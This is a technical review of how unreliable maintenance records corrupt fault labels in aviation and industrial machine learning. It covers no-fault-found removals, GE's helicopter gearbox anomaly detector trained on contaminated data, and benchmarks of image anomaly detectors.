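The no-fault-found rate depends on the definition. ARINC 672, an airline industry guideline, counts only removals whose reason the maintenance process cannot confirm. Khan, Phillips and colleagues (2014), in *No Fault Found events in maintenance engineering Part 1*, want to include faults that mechanics look for on the aircraft and fail to find, even if they remove nothing. They report that most avionics engineers estimate the rate at 30 to 50% for any given system.

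These removals are hard to count because people describe the same outcome in different words. In a survey of about 120 aerospace organisations that Khan and colleagues cite, 56% used "no fault found", 18% "unable to reproduce fault" and 14% "cannot duplicate". Hockley and Lacey give no rate for the Royal Air Force, perhaps because the outcome was poorly recorded. Maintainers they interviewed thought that colleagues under-recorded it, partly because nobody likes to admit defeat, and that phrases such as "tested satis" hid it from managers.

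Pelham and Hockley (2017), in *Analysis of short form maintenance records for NFF*, compared four ways of finding no-fault-found (NFF) cases in maintenance records: the maintainer's own classification, an expert's reading, a phrase search, and a Bayesian text classifier. Pelham (2020), in *What are the safety implications of no fault found?*, which apparently draws on this work, puts the rate at 7 to 20% of work orders, depending on the method, but does not name the fleet. The methods with the lowest and highest rates must disagree about at least 13% of all work orders. Pelham reports good agreement between the experts and the classifier, but both judged the written record without examining the parts.

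A more recent figure comes from GE Aerospace. Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026), in *The record is part of the task*, studied 5,792 repairs of one family of cockpit displays, apparently from 2017 onwards. In 15.7% of them, the workshop replaced neither of the two assemblies that the study tracked. This outcome is close to "no fault found", though a technician could have fixed a fault without a new part.

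| Figure from | What it covers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Avionics, engineers' estimate | 30–50% |
| Pelham | Work orders of an unnamed fleet, by several methods | 7–20% |
| Ihshaish and colleagues | Repairs of one cockpit display, no parts replaced | 15.7% |

These figures have different denominators, so they don't show that the problem has shrunk since 2014. A work order can be for a flat tyre, which is hard to misdiagnose, whereas the problem is worst in avionics boxes.

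### Why no fault found does not clear the part

Pelham points out that a verdict of no confirmed fault has two possible explanations. Either the equipment was sound and someone mistook normal behaviour for a fault, or the fault was real and the maintainer missed it. In the second case, a faulty unit goes back into service.

Tests miss faults mainly because the faults are intermittent. A cracked solder joint may lose contact only when the unit is cold or vibrating, and Khan and colleagues think loose connections probably explain most published cases in electronics. Royal Air Force maintainers complained that tests on the ground cannot reproduce the temperature, vibration and altitude of flight. A bench test also examines the unit without the other systems that normally feed it. When one workshop put units in an environmental chamber, it found problems that its normal tests had not shown.

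Suppose mechanics remove 100 suspect units, of which 70 are faulty. The bench test catches 80% of the faulty units and never fails a sound one. The workshop then confirms 56 faults and reports no fault found for the other 44 units, of which 14, or 32%, are faulty. Wang and colleagues suggest leaving these 44 out of the set of failures, which is reasonable, but using them as healthy examples would put 14 faulty units in the healthy class. Their faults would mostly be intermittent, so the label noise is feature-dependent.

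The workshop may also be right that the unit works, while the aircraft still has a fault. A worn connector between two boxes can produce the symptoms of a failed box. The box then passes every test, but the sensor data from before its removal still contain a real fault. Labelling those flights "faulty" is correct for a detector that only has to detect a fault somewhere in the system, but wrong for one that has to identify the part to replace. The flights after the replacement are a worse problem, because a labelling rule would treat them as healthy although the connector is still worn.

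A unit's history can help to settle such cases. Mechanics call units "rogue" if they keep coming back with faults that no workshop can reproduce. Hockley and Lacey describe a local database that recorded how often each unit had come in and how many hours it had run between visits. Its users could identify and quarantine rogue units, even though each visit might have ended without a finding.

### How Boeing engineers establish a failure

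Wang and colleagues, who build failure predictions for many airlines, treat a removal as unconfirmed evidence of a failure. They check it against other records to find out which part failed, where it was on the aircraft, when it failed and how.

The team identifies each part by reconstructing its history on the aircraft from the tail number, the installation and removal dates, and the part and serial numbers. Airlines usually have to record these numbers, so errors are limited to occasional typos. The part's position is harder to identify because many aircraft carry several copies of a component and the position field is often optional free text. For one component with four possible positions, L1, L2, R1 and R2, the team found 166 different position texts. Messages, complaints, removal reasons and workshop findings often mention the position too, but linking them to the same component and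 resolving contradictions takes work.

Errors in the recorded position are harmful because each one creates two wrong labels. If a valve fails at R1 but the fault is recorded at L1, the normal readings from L1 are labelled "faulty" and the failing valve's readings are labelled "healthy".

The removal date is a poor guide to the time of failure, since an aircraft may fly for a while with a known defect. The minimum equipment list specifies which items may be inoperative for a short period before repair. When one of these items fails, the operator has to record it as a deferred defect, so the first such record probably dates the failure. Crew complaints and messages from the on-board monitoring system can supplement or replace that record. Once engineers know roughly which flight it was, they may find the moment of failure more reliably in the sensor data than in written records. But the output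 of a detector trained on the same sensors will then match labels that were partly derived from its own inputs, as in the oil-field study by Bassey and colleagues.

Workshop findings and teardown reports usually show how the part failed, but Wang and colleagues warn that it can be very difficult to tell which of several damaged pieces failed first, regardless of the report's conclusion. They also look for events that change the sensor data without any failure, such as new control software, a replaced sensor that feeds the part's control loop, or months on the ground during the pandemic.

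The paper gives no figures for how many removals remain after these checks, how often two engineers would reach the same verdict, or how much the better labels improved the predictions. It does explain why the effort may be worthwhile. Filtering usually leaves only a few hundred component histories to learn from, so each wrong label does far more damage than it would among thousands.

### A flight school's before-and-after labels

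Few researchers have access to such records. Yang and Desell (2022) published a substitute with simpler labels in *A Large-Scale Annotated Multivariate Time Series Aviation Maintenance Dataset from the NGAFID*. The dataset contains 28,935 flights of Cessna 172s from one flight school, grouped around 2,111 unplanned maintenance events. For each event, it includes up to five flights before and five after, plus any flights during the maintenance period. Each flight has readings from 23 sensors every second, including cylinder temperatures, oil pressure, fuel flow and airspeed.

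For their tests, Yang and Desell kept the 19 most common types of problem and only the flights within two days of the maintenance. They labelled the 5,602 flights before maintenance as faulty and the 5,844 flights after it as healthy.

Both labels rest on assumptions. American rules forbid flying with a detected problem of this kind, so someone must have noticed it during or after the last flight before the maintenance. The label for the earlier flights assumes that the fault was already there, although nobody had noticed anything. This is plausible for a slowly leaking gasket, the most common problem in the data, but less so for sudden damage. The healthy label assumes that the repair worked and that nothing else was wrong with the aircraft.

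The best network trained only to separate the two classes reached 76.0% accuracy on flights it had not seen, compared with 51% for always answering "healthy". Its average loss on these flights was 0.526, compared with 0.693 for a detector that gave every flight a 50% chance of a fault. Its average loss on the training flights was 0.003, so it gave the recorded label of a typical training flight a probability of 99.7%.

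Yang and Desell put the gap down to overfitting, which is certainly part of it. But large networks can fit even random labels perfectly, so the tiny training loss is no evidence that the labels are right. The held-out labels come from the same rule, so they don't help either. If the wrong ones are spread evenly over both classes and are unrelated to the network's own mistakes, a measured accuracy of 76% fits several quite different situations:

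| Held-out labels that are wrong | True accuracy behind a measured 76% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 76% |
| 10% | 82.5% |
| 20% | 93% |
| 24% | 100% |

The true accuracy could also be lower than 76%, if the labels are wrong in a systematic way that the network has learnt to copy. Some of the errors may not come from wrong labels. A missing screw in an engine baffle may not affect any of the 23 readings, or its effect may be much smaller than those of the weather and the pilot. The label would then be correct, but no detector could reproduce it from those readings.

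Only verified labels could distinguish between these explanations, and outsiders cannot produce them. To protect privacy, the public version omits the aircraft's serial numbers, flight dates and maintenance log text, which Boeing's engineers would start with.

The way the flights were divided raises a further doubt. Yang and Desell say only that they used five-fold cross-validation. If flights around one event fell into both the training and test sets, the network could have learnt to recognise that aircraft on those days. Their results for gasket problems leave this possibility open. The network recognised flights several places before the repair about as often as the last flight before it, which they take as a sign that it can detect the problem early. But a growing leak should be easier to detect near the repair, so the similar rates fit either a steady leak or a network that had learnt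 something other than the leak.

Researchers still use these labels. *LiteInception* (2026) trains on the same 5,844 "normal" and 5,602 "faulty" flights. *A Heterogeneous Long-Micro Scale Cascading Architecture for General Aviation Health Management* (2026) acknowledges that some labels are ambiguous because the maintenance records are complex.

A newer airline dataset uses more cautious labelling rules. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pneuma*, collected 71,451 flights of four Airbus and Boeing types and nine faults in the bleed air system, which supplies compressed air to the rest of the aircraft. Their labels are based on documented fault events that record the component, the time and a diagnosis. The 100 flights before an event count as warnings, and the normal class excludes the 500 flights before an event and the 50 after it. Flights between 101 and 500 before an event get no label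 in the tasks that separate normal from faulty flights, which keeps early damage out of the normal class.

Because of the wide gap, normal and warning flights may be months apart, so a model could learn to distinguish between seasons or software versions. The flight school's two-day window mostly avoids this problem. The aircraft may also have been healthy a hundred flights before the fault. Lin and colleagues base the length of the window on operational experience and don't measure how early the symptoms begin.

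### Letting a model weigh the sources

Boeing's engineers combine records by judgement. A calculation can also combine them if someone knows how reliable each record is. In the earlier example, a unit with no fault found still had a 32% chance of being faulty, or odds of 0.47 to 1. If a deferred-defect record exists for 80% of real failures and 10% of other removals, finding one multiplies the odds by 8 and raises the chance to 79%. If an on-board message accompanies 60% of failures and 20% of other removals, finding one as well multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the chance to 92%.

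Two ordinary records can therefore outweigh a clean bench test, but the calculation assumes that the records are independent. If the crew deferred the item only because the message appeared, the two records count as one piece of evidence, and the chance stays near 79%. Estimating the percentages also requires a set of removals whose true cause is known.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *ADMoE*, let a network learn how to use the sources. Their setting is computer security, where old detection rules each give a cheap and unreliable verdict on the same piece of data. ADMoE is an addition to an existing anomaly detector, and works as follows:

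1. The detector's first layers process the data. All label sources share them, so the network can learn whatever the sources agree on.
2. The next layer consists of several small sub-networks, called experts (four in the tests).
3. A gating function looks at the data and at the verdicts of all the sources, and gives each expert a weight. Only the two experts with the highest weights are used.
4. The output is the weighted sum of the two experts' results.
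5. Training compares the output with the verdict of a randomly chosen source, or with all of them, as if they were correct. An extra penalty keeps the gating function from always choosing the same experts.

No expert is assigned to a particular source. The hope is that the experts become good at different kinds of data, for which different sources are trustworthy.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on seven public datasets and on a company's own security data. The public sets had no unreliable labels, so they made four sets for each by training classifiers on a small part of the true labels and using their predictions. The security data had three real sources for 5,525 examples, 378 of them anomalies. With the same kind of small network throughout, and with the simulated sources at a very low quality, the AUROC was:

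| How the sources were used | Average of all eight datasets | Security data only |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| Majority vote of the sources | 68.4% | 76.5% |
| One model per source, scores averaged | 77.2% | 75.3% |
| ADMoE | 80.0% | 77.7% |

On average, majority voting did worse than relying on a single source. A likely reason is that anomalies are rare. If three sources each independently record 30% of the real faults, only about 22% of the faults appear in two or more sources, and a majority vote labels the rest healthy.

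The result on the security data deserves the most weight because only that data had real unreliable labels. There, ADMoE improved on the single source by about 4 points and on the vote by about 1. With better simulated labels, the average gain over a single source was 10 points. Under heavy noise, the full method did only about 2% better on average than a network without the expert layer that received the sources' verdicts as extra inputs. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from feeding in the verdicts.

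That step limits ADMoE's use in maintenance, because the network also needs the verdicts for every new example. Verdicts from security rules and on-board messages are available immediately, but a workshop finding arrives weeks after the flight the detector was supposed to check. ADMoE would therefore be better for cleaning up old labels than for raising an alarm in flight, unless it were restricted to the sources available at the time.

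Manual corroboration still has advantages over ADMoE for aircraft. ADMoE needs a yes-or-no label from every source for each example, so someone must first match the complaint, the message and the workshop report to the same valve at the same position, which is most of the engineers' work. The engineers also know how each record is produced, for instance that an operator must log a deferred defect, while a network would have to learn this from a few hundred failures. However, the engineers' judgement is slow, and the Boeing paper does not measure how often they are wrong.

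The two approaches could be combined. ADMoE accepts verified labels as one more source with a higher weight. On two of the datasets, adding 8% of the true labels worked as well as training on all of them. In an airline, teardown reports could supply the verified labels, though they mainly cover parts that someone thought worth opening.

### Reading failures out of maintenance text

Much of the evidence that engineers corroborate is free text. Language models can sort this text for aircraft, as they do for wind turbines. *LogSyn* (Agarwal, Chatterjee and Chatterjee, 2025) used GPT-4 or Gemini to process 6,169 maintenance entries, mostly for Cessna 172s. Each entry describes the problem and the action taken. Given two or three worked examples, the model returns a summary, the failed component and one of eight categories, such as "Powerplant – Sealing & Gaskets".

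Its categories matched the reference labels in 90.2% of cases, against 89.0% without the worked examples. The macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines misses and false alarms and counts every category equally, rose from 0.69 to 0.76. The gasket category holds 3,454 of the entries, so a program that always answered "gasket" would be right 56% of the time. Both figures depend on reference labels that came from Gemini. The researchers corrected the labels they thought were wrong, so any Gemini mistake that looked plausible to them would count as a correct answer.

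The categories omit the most useful distinction for labelling sensor data. One covers routine servicing and another covers pilots' complaints with no identified component, but none covers a suspected fault that nobody could find. In one of the three sample rows, the problem is an engine that choked and lost power on departure, but the recorded action is drilling a hole to stop a crack. The mismatch may be a copying error in the paper's table or an oddity of the log, but either way the output is a confident "structural components".

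The GE study provides a better test, because its labels do not come from text. Ihshaish and colleagues took them from parts transactions, the stock records showing which assemblies a repair used. There were four classes: processor assembly, key panel, both, or neither. They trained the same type of network on three different texts about each repair and tested it on 1,159 others:

| Text the network reads | When someone writes it | Macro-F1 |
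|---|---|---|
| Customer's fault report | Before the unit reaches the workshop | 0.33 |
| Technician's report | After diagnosis | 0.78 |
| Repair action | During or after the repair | 0.91 |

The choice of text mattered far more than the network or its word representation, which changed the score by at most 0.09. Crew complaints are the earliest evidence of a failure but the weakest basis for identifying the part. The repair text scores highest partly because it often states what the technician replaced.

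Parts transactions are not verified labels either. The workshop may replace a good assembly along with a bad one, or an intermittent fault may pass the test and lead to no replacement. GE's engineers and one academic colleague reviewed all 168 of the network's answers that had been counted as errors on technicians' reports in an earlier test set of 1,279 repairs. They judged that the network had misread the text in 35 cases, and that the text supported the network's answer over the transaction in 126. In 61 of those 126 cases, the report described a faulty part but the stock records showed no replacement. The remaining seven errors concerned faults outside the four classes.

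If that judgement is right, most of the network's apparent errors were disagreements between two human records. But the evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because the reviewers could see the network's answer while they judged, nobody measured how well they agreed with each other, and they did not check the repairs that the network had classified "correctly". Ihshaish and colleagues therefore don't use the audit to estimate how many transaction labels are wrong. They suggest that engineers could use disagreements between records to choose which repairs to re-examine, once this has been tested in a blinded trial.

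## Helicopter gearboxes whose records contain unknown faults

Helicopter operators often have less evidence about faults than GE's engineers, who could compare each display repair with a stock record and a technician's report. When operators remove a gearbox because its vibration looks wrong, they may never find out whether it was damaged, so their vibration records contain faults that nobody has labelled.

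In 2002, mechanics removed the main gearbox of a Super Puma helicopter after a warning of metal chips. They found a large crack in the bevel pinion, a cone-shaped gear in the drive from the engines to the rotor. Several vibration readings had been drifting, but the monitoring system had raised no alert. The chip warning was luck, because this type of crack normally sheds no debris and the fragment came from a secondary crack. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) then commissioned GE Aviation to develop a better detector, which Bristow Helicopters tried out on its North Sea fleet of AS332L Super Pumas. The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes this research.

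### Why GE modelled normal vibration

A detector trained on labelled faults would need examples of every kind of gearbox damage. Such damage is rare, so no large collection of examples exists. GE's engineers also pointed out that nobody knew how large the collection would need to be, since the same fault can produce different symptoms in different gearboxes. Healthy readings are plentiful, so the engineers modelled normal vibration and looked for departures from it.

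An earlier study for the CAA had shown that this could work on a test rig with deliberately damaged gears, where the researchers knew which readings came from before the damage. Nobody knew which readings from Bristow's fleet were healthy, because repair shops rarely reported what they found in a removed gearbox, sensor and wiring faults went unnoticed for long periods, and maintenance changed the vibration, often abruptly. The engineers therefore assumed that most of the historical readings were healthy and that an unknown share were not. Undetected faults in training data that is assumed to be normal are called contamination.

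Removal records for these gearboxes were no more reliable than those for other aircraft parts. Bristow once rejected a gearbox for high vibration because the company's monitoring expert was away, although the data pointed to a faulty sensor.

### From a vibration signal to a fitness score

An accelerometer on the gearbox casing picks up the vibration of many gears at once. To isolate one gear's vibration, the monitoring system cuts the signal into pieces as long as one revolution of that gear's shaft and averages them. Vibration in step with the shaft remains, and most of the rest cancels out. From the averaged signal, the system computes numbers called condition indicators, which include the overall vibration energy, the vibration at once and twice the shaft speed, the strength of the tone that the meshing teeth produce, and the energy left over when the regular tones are removed.

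The existing system compared each indicator with its own limit. GE instead modelled up to eight indicators together with a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped distributions, or clusters:

p(x) = w₁N₁(x) + w₂N₂(x) + … + w_K N_K(x)

Here x is one set of indicator values, each N is a cluster with its own centre and spread, and the weights w add up to 1. A fitting algorithm adjusts the centres, spreads and weights to make the training readings as probable as possible. The model uses several clusters because each gearbox has its own typical vibration level and the fleet's readings form irregular shapes, which a single bell curve would fit poorly. The output is the fitness score, log p(x), which falls as a reading becomes less like the training data.

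Suppose, for simplicity, that the model has one cluster and that its eight indicators are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An indicator that is 2 standard deviations from its mean lowers the score by 2²/2 = 2 points. If all eight are that far out, the score falls by 16 points, as much as if a single indicator had moved 5.7 standard deviations. No indicator would have crossed a limit set at 3 standard deviations, yet a healthy gearbox would produce a score this low in only about 1 in 10,000 readings.

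Real indicators are correlated. In the pinion data, two measures of leftover energy had a correlation of 0.97, so treating them as independent, as the example does, would count the same evidence twice. The clusters in GE's first version could not represent such correlations. The second version allowed the clusters to tilt, so it could represent them and also flag two indicators that had stopped moving together.

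### Removing suspect clusters

A mixture fitted to contaminated data gives hidden faults good scores because it is fitted to them too. For example, suppose 95% of an indicator's readings are in a healthy cluster around 0 and 5% are in a cluster around 8 from a faulty sensor, both with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 8 scores log(0.05 × 0.4), or −3.9. A healthy reading 2.4 standard deviations from the mean scores about the same, so the sensor fault looks only mildly unusual. Without the second cluster, the reading of 8 would score about −33.

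GE's method therefore fits a mixture to all the data and then deletes the clusters that don't seem to represent normal behaviour. Nobody has to mark the bad readings beforehand. The difficulty is deciding which clusters to delete, and the method does so in four steps:

1. Fit more clusters than a standard criterion would recommend. With the recommended number, abnormal and normal readings tend to share a cluster, and deleting it would remove both.
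2. Tag each reading with its installation, meaning a particular component in a particular gearbox on a particular aircraft over a certain period.
3. Measure how well each cluster represents the fleet in general rather than one or two installations.
4. Rank the clusters by this measure and delete the least general ones until a preset limit is reached.

GE tried two measures for the third step. The simpler one is entropy, −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ, where qᵢ is the share of the cluster's readings that come from installation i. A cluster with equal shares from 16 installations has an entropy of 4 bits, and a cluster from a single installation has an entropy of 0. Clusters with low entropy are suspect, since a normal pattern should occur on many aircraft.

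Entropy could miss faults near the edge of the normal data, because extreme readings from broken sensors dominated the result. These less obvious faults matter most, because a cracking gear may look ordinary for the fleet but unusual compared with its nearest neighbours in the data. The method that GE adopted builds the installation tags into the mixture model. It scores each cluster by a normalised likelihood, computed with cross-validation (fitting the model to part of the data and checking it on the rest).

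The limit in the fourth step is called the anomaly tuning parameter. The CAA paper describes it in one place as the estimated percentage of abnormal training data, and in another as the largest permitted change in the likelihood score when clusters are deleted. Its usual value is 1 or 2, but GE chose 8 for Bristow's fleet because sensor faults were so common. Engineers set it by judging how bad the data are, much like the rough noise rate that Rombach and colleagues asked for in the ventilation study.

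### Levels, trends and the probability of anomaly

A gearbox can be abnormal because it vibrates unusually for the fleet, or because its own vibration is changing. GE built a separate model for each case. Both first discard physically impossible values and remove isolated spikes of one or two readings. The absolute model uses the remaining indicator values unchanged. The trend model subtracts the median of the installation's history so far, so a new value of 46 becomes 6 if the median is 40. This removes differences between gearboxes, but it cannot distinguish a sudden step after maintenance from a slowly growing fault.

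Most components had an absolute and a trend model using the eight indicators, and another of each using two measures of sudden knocks and wear. The 35 components had 136 models in total. In the first version, each model had its own alarm threshold on the fitness score, typically set so that about 0.5% of the distribution fitted to the training scores lay beyond it. The system raised an alert when three of the last four readings crossed the threshold.

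These thresholds were unreliable because the lowest training scores could come largely from three or four faulty installations. For the second version, GE generated artificial readings from the cleaned model, picked out the extreme ones and fitted a distribution to their scores. This distribution converts any fitness score into a "probability of anomaly" between 0 and 1, so a single threshold of 0.9 could be used for all the models. The probability of anomaly measures how extreme a reading is compared with what the model of normal vibration would produce, not how likely a fault is, and a loose cable can score as highly as a cracked gear.

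### The cracked pinion as a test

GE trained the first pinion models on 70,343 readings from 60 main gearboxes, leaving out the gearbox with the cracked pinion. For the cracked pinion, the trend score started high and stable, then dropped steeply and crossed the alarm threshold about 40 hours before the gearbox came off the aircraft. The absolute model raised an alert only at the end. After GE rebuilt the models, the absolute model also gave about 40 hours' warning.

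The individual indicators show why the old system did not raise an alarm. Only one, a measure of how much the tooth-meshing tone fluctuates, was high relative to the fleet, and it had been high before the crack grew. Another, the vibration at a multiple of the shaft speed, showed a clear trend but looked harmless next to readings from faulty sensors on other aircraft. The trend stood out once GE had removed the influence of those readings. This is the best evidence in the study that deleting clusters helps, although the paper does not compare the detector with an ordinary mixture model fitted to the same data.

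The test includes only one gearbox fault, which was the reason for the project. The gearbox had also flown with a different operator, CHC Scotia, but the model probably did not just detect an unfamiliar aircraft, because its scores were high before the trend began.

At least six other gearboxes were below the threshold along with the cracked one. Five had values that suggested sensor problems, and one had gone through a series of maintenance actions. An engineer would have had to pick out the cracked gearbox by the shape of its trace, which fell quickly and smoothly after a long stable period.

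### The trials of 2006 and 2008

Bristow trialled the detector for six months in 2006 and for most of 2008. Each night the company's vibration data went to a GE server in Southampton, and Bristow's engineers viewed the results in a web browser. In the second trial, GE's staff also checked the alerts and sent a daily report on the ones that needed attention.

| | 2006 trial | 2008 trial |
|---|---|---|
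| Flying hours | 9,951 | 11,096 |
| Alerts from the existing system | 1,381 | 1,749 |
| Alerts from the new detector | 1,484 | 1,509 |
| New detector, flying hours per alert | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| New detector with a threshold of 0.98 | – | 587 |

The new detector raised about as many alerts as the old system in 2006 and 14% fewer per flying hour in 2008. The 2008 comparison overstates the new detector's advantage because its count includes only alerts that passed the three-in-four rule, while the old system's count is of raw alerts, some of which a new filter in that system could by then hide from the operator.

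Raising the threshold to 0.98, a value GE had chosen for a trial on military Chinooks, would have cut alerts in 2008 by 61%. Of the 15 cases GE selected from 2007 and 2008 to illustrate the detector's performance, 14 would still have triggered an alert, but this is little evidence about faults that nobody noticed.

The CAA paper does not trace all of the roughly 3,000 alerts to their causes. It describes 15 selected cases from each trial report, the second set including three from 2007. Sorted by outcome, they divide like this:

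| Outcome | 2006 cases | 2007–2008 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the monitoring equipment | 7 | 2 |
| Aircraft fault, found or suspected | 4 | 8 |
| False, premature or needing no action | 2 | 1 |
| Unexplained | 2 | 4 |

These figures cannot give a false alarm rate, because GE chose the cases as illustrations and a single persistent fault could generate many alerts. The detector's advantage was clearest in 2006, when it revealed five equipment faults that the old system had missed. One was a faulty data-processing unit. When mechanics moved it between two helicopters, the alerts moved with it, which gave physical evidence for the diagnosis. In 2007 and 2008 the old system also responded to most of the selected cases, but the new detector usually gave an earlier and clearer indication.

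The evidence on gearbox faults is much weaker. Bristow asked the manufacturer, Eurocopter, for workshop reports on several removed gearboxes and received none during either trial. In one case, all three sensors around a ring gear showed a rising trend, but the old system raised no alert. Bristow rejected the gearbox in March 2006 because of metal particles, but nobody established where the metal came from or whether the trend was related to the particles.

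Without such reports, GE counted a fault indication as correct if the operator decided maintenance was necessary and the data returned to normal afterwards. A false alarm can pass this test if the operator replaces the gearbox, because a healthy gearbox that vibrates unusually strongly will probably be replaced by one that vibrates less. The paper describes a worn or damaged part in only four of the 12 suspected aircraft faults: two sets of tail rotor bearings, a bearing mount, and a fan that had rubbed against its casing. None of these parts was among the gears that the project had set out to monitor, and the new detector had missed one of the four faults.

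### Faults that look normal, and healthy gearboxes that don't

The fault that the detector missed in 2006 shows the main weakness of learning what is normal from records that contain unknown faults. Mechanics found damaged hinge bearings in a tail rotor after the old system reported increased vibration at the shaft speed. The new detector's scores changed, but not enough to trigger an alert. Other aircraft had suffered similar bearing damage after a change of grease. GE's investigation suggested that readings related to this problem might have been in the training data, which would have made the damage look more normal.

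Deleting clusters offers little protection against a fault shared by many gearboxes, because the method treats a pattern as healthy when it occurs in many installations. If a bad batch of grease damages bearings on half the fleet, the method is more likely to treat that damage as healthy than it is an unusual but healthy gearbox. The rebuilt models gave each installation equal influence, which stopped one gearbox with thousands of bad readings from dominating, but this does not help when many gearboxes have the same fault.

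GE also suspected that the eight-indicator model missed the fault because it was too insensitive to a change in a single indicator. The engineers therefore added a model for important shafts that used only the vibration at one and two times the shaft speed, and this model did raise alerts on the missed case. Since they built it in response to that case, the result doesn't show how it would perform on new cases. The old system's fixed limit had caught the fault, which is a good reason to keep simple limits alongside a learned model.

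The opposite error is to delete a cluster that represents rare but healthy behaviour. GE demonstrated the method on a well-known set of measurements from 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species. An ordinary mixture gave all three species similar scores. After the deletion step, one species scored far lower than the others, although it made up a third of the data and its flowers were different, not defective. A healthy gearbox with an unusual tooth profile could get a low score for the same reason.

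Something like this may have happened in the second trial. One newly installed gearbox triggered alerts immediately, and GE speculated that its teeth might have a small error in shape or spacing. Another had an abnormally weak tooth-meshing tone that returned to the normal range over about a month, for no known reason. Such alerts take up engineers' time, but wrongly deleting a healthy cluster leads to extra alerts rather than missed faults. Extra alerts are the better mistake for a gearbox whose failure could bring down the helicopter, as long as the engineers keep taking them seriously.

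Cleaning the training data cannot help if a fault leaves no trace in the indicators. The averaging step removes vibration that isn't in step with a shaft, which usually includes the knocks from a damaged bearing. According to the CAA paper, for example, metal particles in these gearboxes often come from the bearing that supports the rotor mast, which the monitoring system does not detect.

An accident near Turøy, Norway, in April 2016 showed how serious this gap can be. The main rotor of an EC225, a later type of Super Puma, came off in flight, and all 13 people on board died. Norwegian investigators traced the accident to a fatigue crack in a planet gear, one of the small gears that circle inside the main gearbox. The crack started at the surface where the gear serves as the outer ring of its own bearing, then grew largely below the surface. It shed little metal, and neither the chip detectors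 nor the vibration monitoring gave a warning. The AS332L trials included models for planet gears, but a model of normal vibration cannot detect a crack that barely changes the vibration.

### What followed

The CAA concluded that the detector was effective and practical, and recommended it for all British offshore helicopter fleets. It also asked manufacturers and overhaul shops to record the condition of every gearbox they opened and report it to operators. Those records would supply verified labels, which could be used to test the detector even if there were too few to train one. *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data* (CAA, 2012) applied the method to tail rotors. It used data from three aircraft that had been in accidents or incidents, so at least some of the faults were known.

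*Assessing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance* (2026) measures how much worse a detector performs when it is trained without labels, a comparison that GE could not make. It uses about 743,000 readings from helicopter engines, each with seven sensor values and a fault label. It compares several ordinary classifiers trained on the labels with an autoencoder trained without them. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it.

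Such a comparison is possible because the dataset contains many labelled anomalies, which Bristow's gearbox records did not. Having so many anomalies makes the dataset a poor guide to a fleet where a cracked gear may occur once in a decade. Any mistakes in its labels would also favour the classifiers, which can learn to copy them.

Berrouche (2026), in *From Noise to Prognosis*, aims to detect gear damage while it is still faint by processing the vibration signal itself. The method builds physical knowledge of rotating machinery into the processing and limits how much each further step may enhance the result. It should depend less on a fleet's history, so hidden faults in old records would harm it less. It could also improve the indicators that a fleet model uses, since the two approaches address different weaknesses. But if engineers set the alarm threshold from fleet data, unknown faults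 in those data could still affect it.

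## Inspection images with defects hidden among the normal ones

GE could not measure how much hidden faults harmed its vibration models because nobody knew which readings contained them. Researchers can measure this harm with photographs of manufactured products by replacing some images of sound products with images of known defects, much as the ventilation study flipped labels.

Factories usually train anomaly detectors on images of products that passed inspection, but inspectors miss some defects. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people miss up to 25% of certain types of defect. If 20 of 1,000 products are defective and inspectors miss a quarter of them, 5 defective products end up among the 985 that pass, a contamination rate of about 0.5%.

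### Memory banks and reconstruction

PatchCore, a widely used detector, keeps a memory bank of what normal products look like:

1. A network pretrained on a large general image collection divides each training image into about 1,000 patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers.
2. The bank keeps about a tenth of the patches. The selection repeatedly adds the patch that is least like those already in the bank, so that the bank covers as much variety as possible.
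3. For a new product, the detector measures the distance from each patch to the nearest stored one.
4. The largest distance, slightly adjusted, is the score of the image. All the distances together form a map of where the defect is.

Suppose patches of undamaged metal usually lie within a distance of 2 from a stored patch, and a scratch lies at 6. If one scratched product is included in the training set by mistake, the next similar scratch may lie at only 1.5, within the normal range. This can happen however many images of undamaged products the set contains. The rule for selecting which patches to store increases the risk because it favours unusual patches, so it is more likely to keep the scratch than an ordinary piece of metal.

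Reconstruction detectors, such as the autoencoder in the helicopter engine study, store no examples and flag a fault when the reconstruction error is large. Reverse distillation applies this idea to the features of a pretrained teacher network. A student network learns to rebuild these features from a compressed version. It rebuilds them well for sound material and badly for defects, so the mismatch at each location serves as the defect score.

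If the training images include defective ones, the student can learn to rebuild defects too, but doing so lowers its training loss only a little. Training minimises the average loss over all locations in all images, and *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that defects typically cover less than 1% of an image. Even if 16% of the images are defective, defects make up less than 0.16% of the locations.

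### A benchmark with 4, 8 and 16% defective images

Baitieva and colleagues tested eight detectors on 15 products: two kinds of pill, 12 components such as screws and connectors, and one product with more than 20 types of defect from real production. They replaced 4, 8 or 16% of the normal training images with defective images from the test set, and averaged the results of three runs with different random choices.

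Besides the AUROC for whole images, the table gives a location score, which measures how well the detector's map covers each defective region. It also gives the share of good parts that the detector could pass automatically if the factory accepted missing 2% of the defective ones.

| Measure | Detector | 0% defective | 4% | 8% | 16% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | PatchCore | 89.2% | 87.3% | 86.3% | 84.7% |
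| | Reverse distillation | 87.5% | 85.4% | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| | InReaCh | 71.6% | 78.9% | 79.7% | 78.5% |
| Location score | PatchCore | 91.4% | 81.9% | 81.1% | 79.7% |
| | Reverse distillation | 92.9% | 91.5% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| | InReaCh | 75.4% | 77.4% | 77.0% | 77.4% |
| Good parts passed | PatchCore | 37.0% | 30.0% | 33.1% | 26.8% |
| | Reverse distillation | 33.1% | 30.0% | 30.9% | 30.6% |
| | InReaCh | 15.9% | 18.7% | 18.3% | 19.1% |

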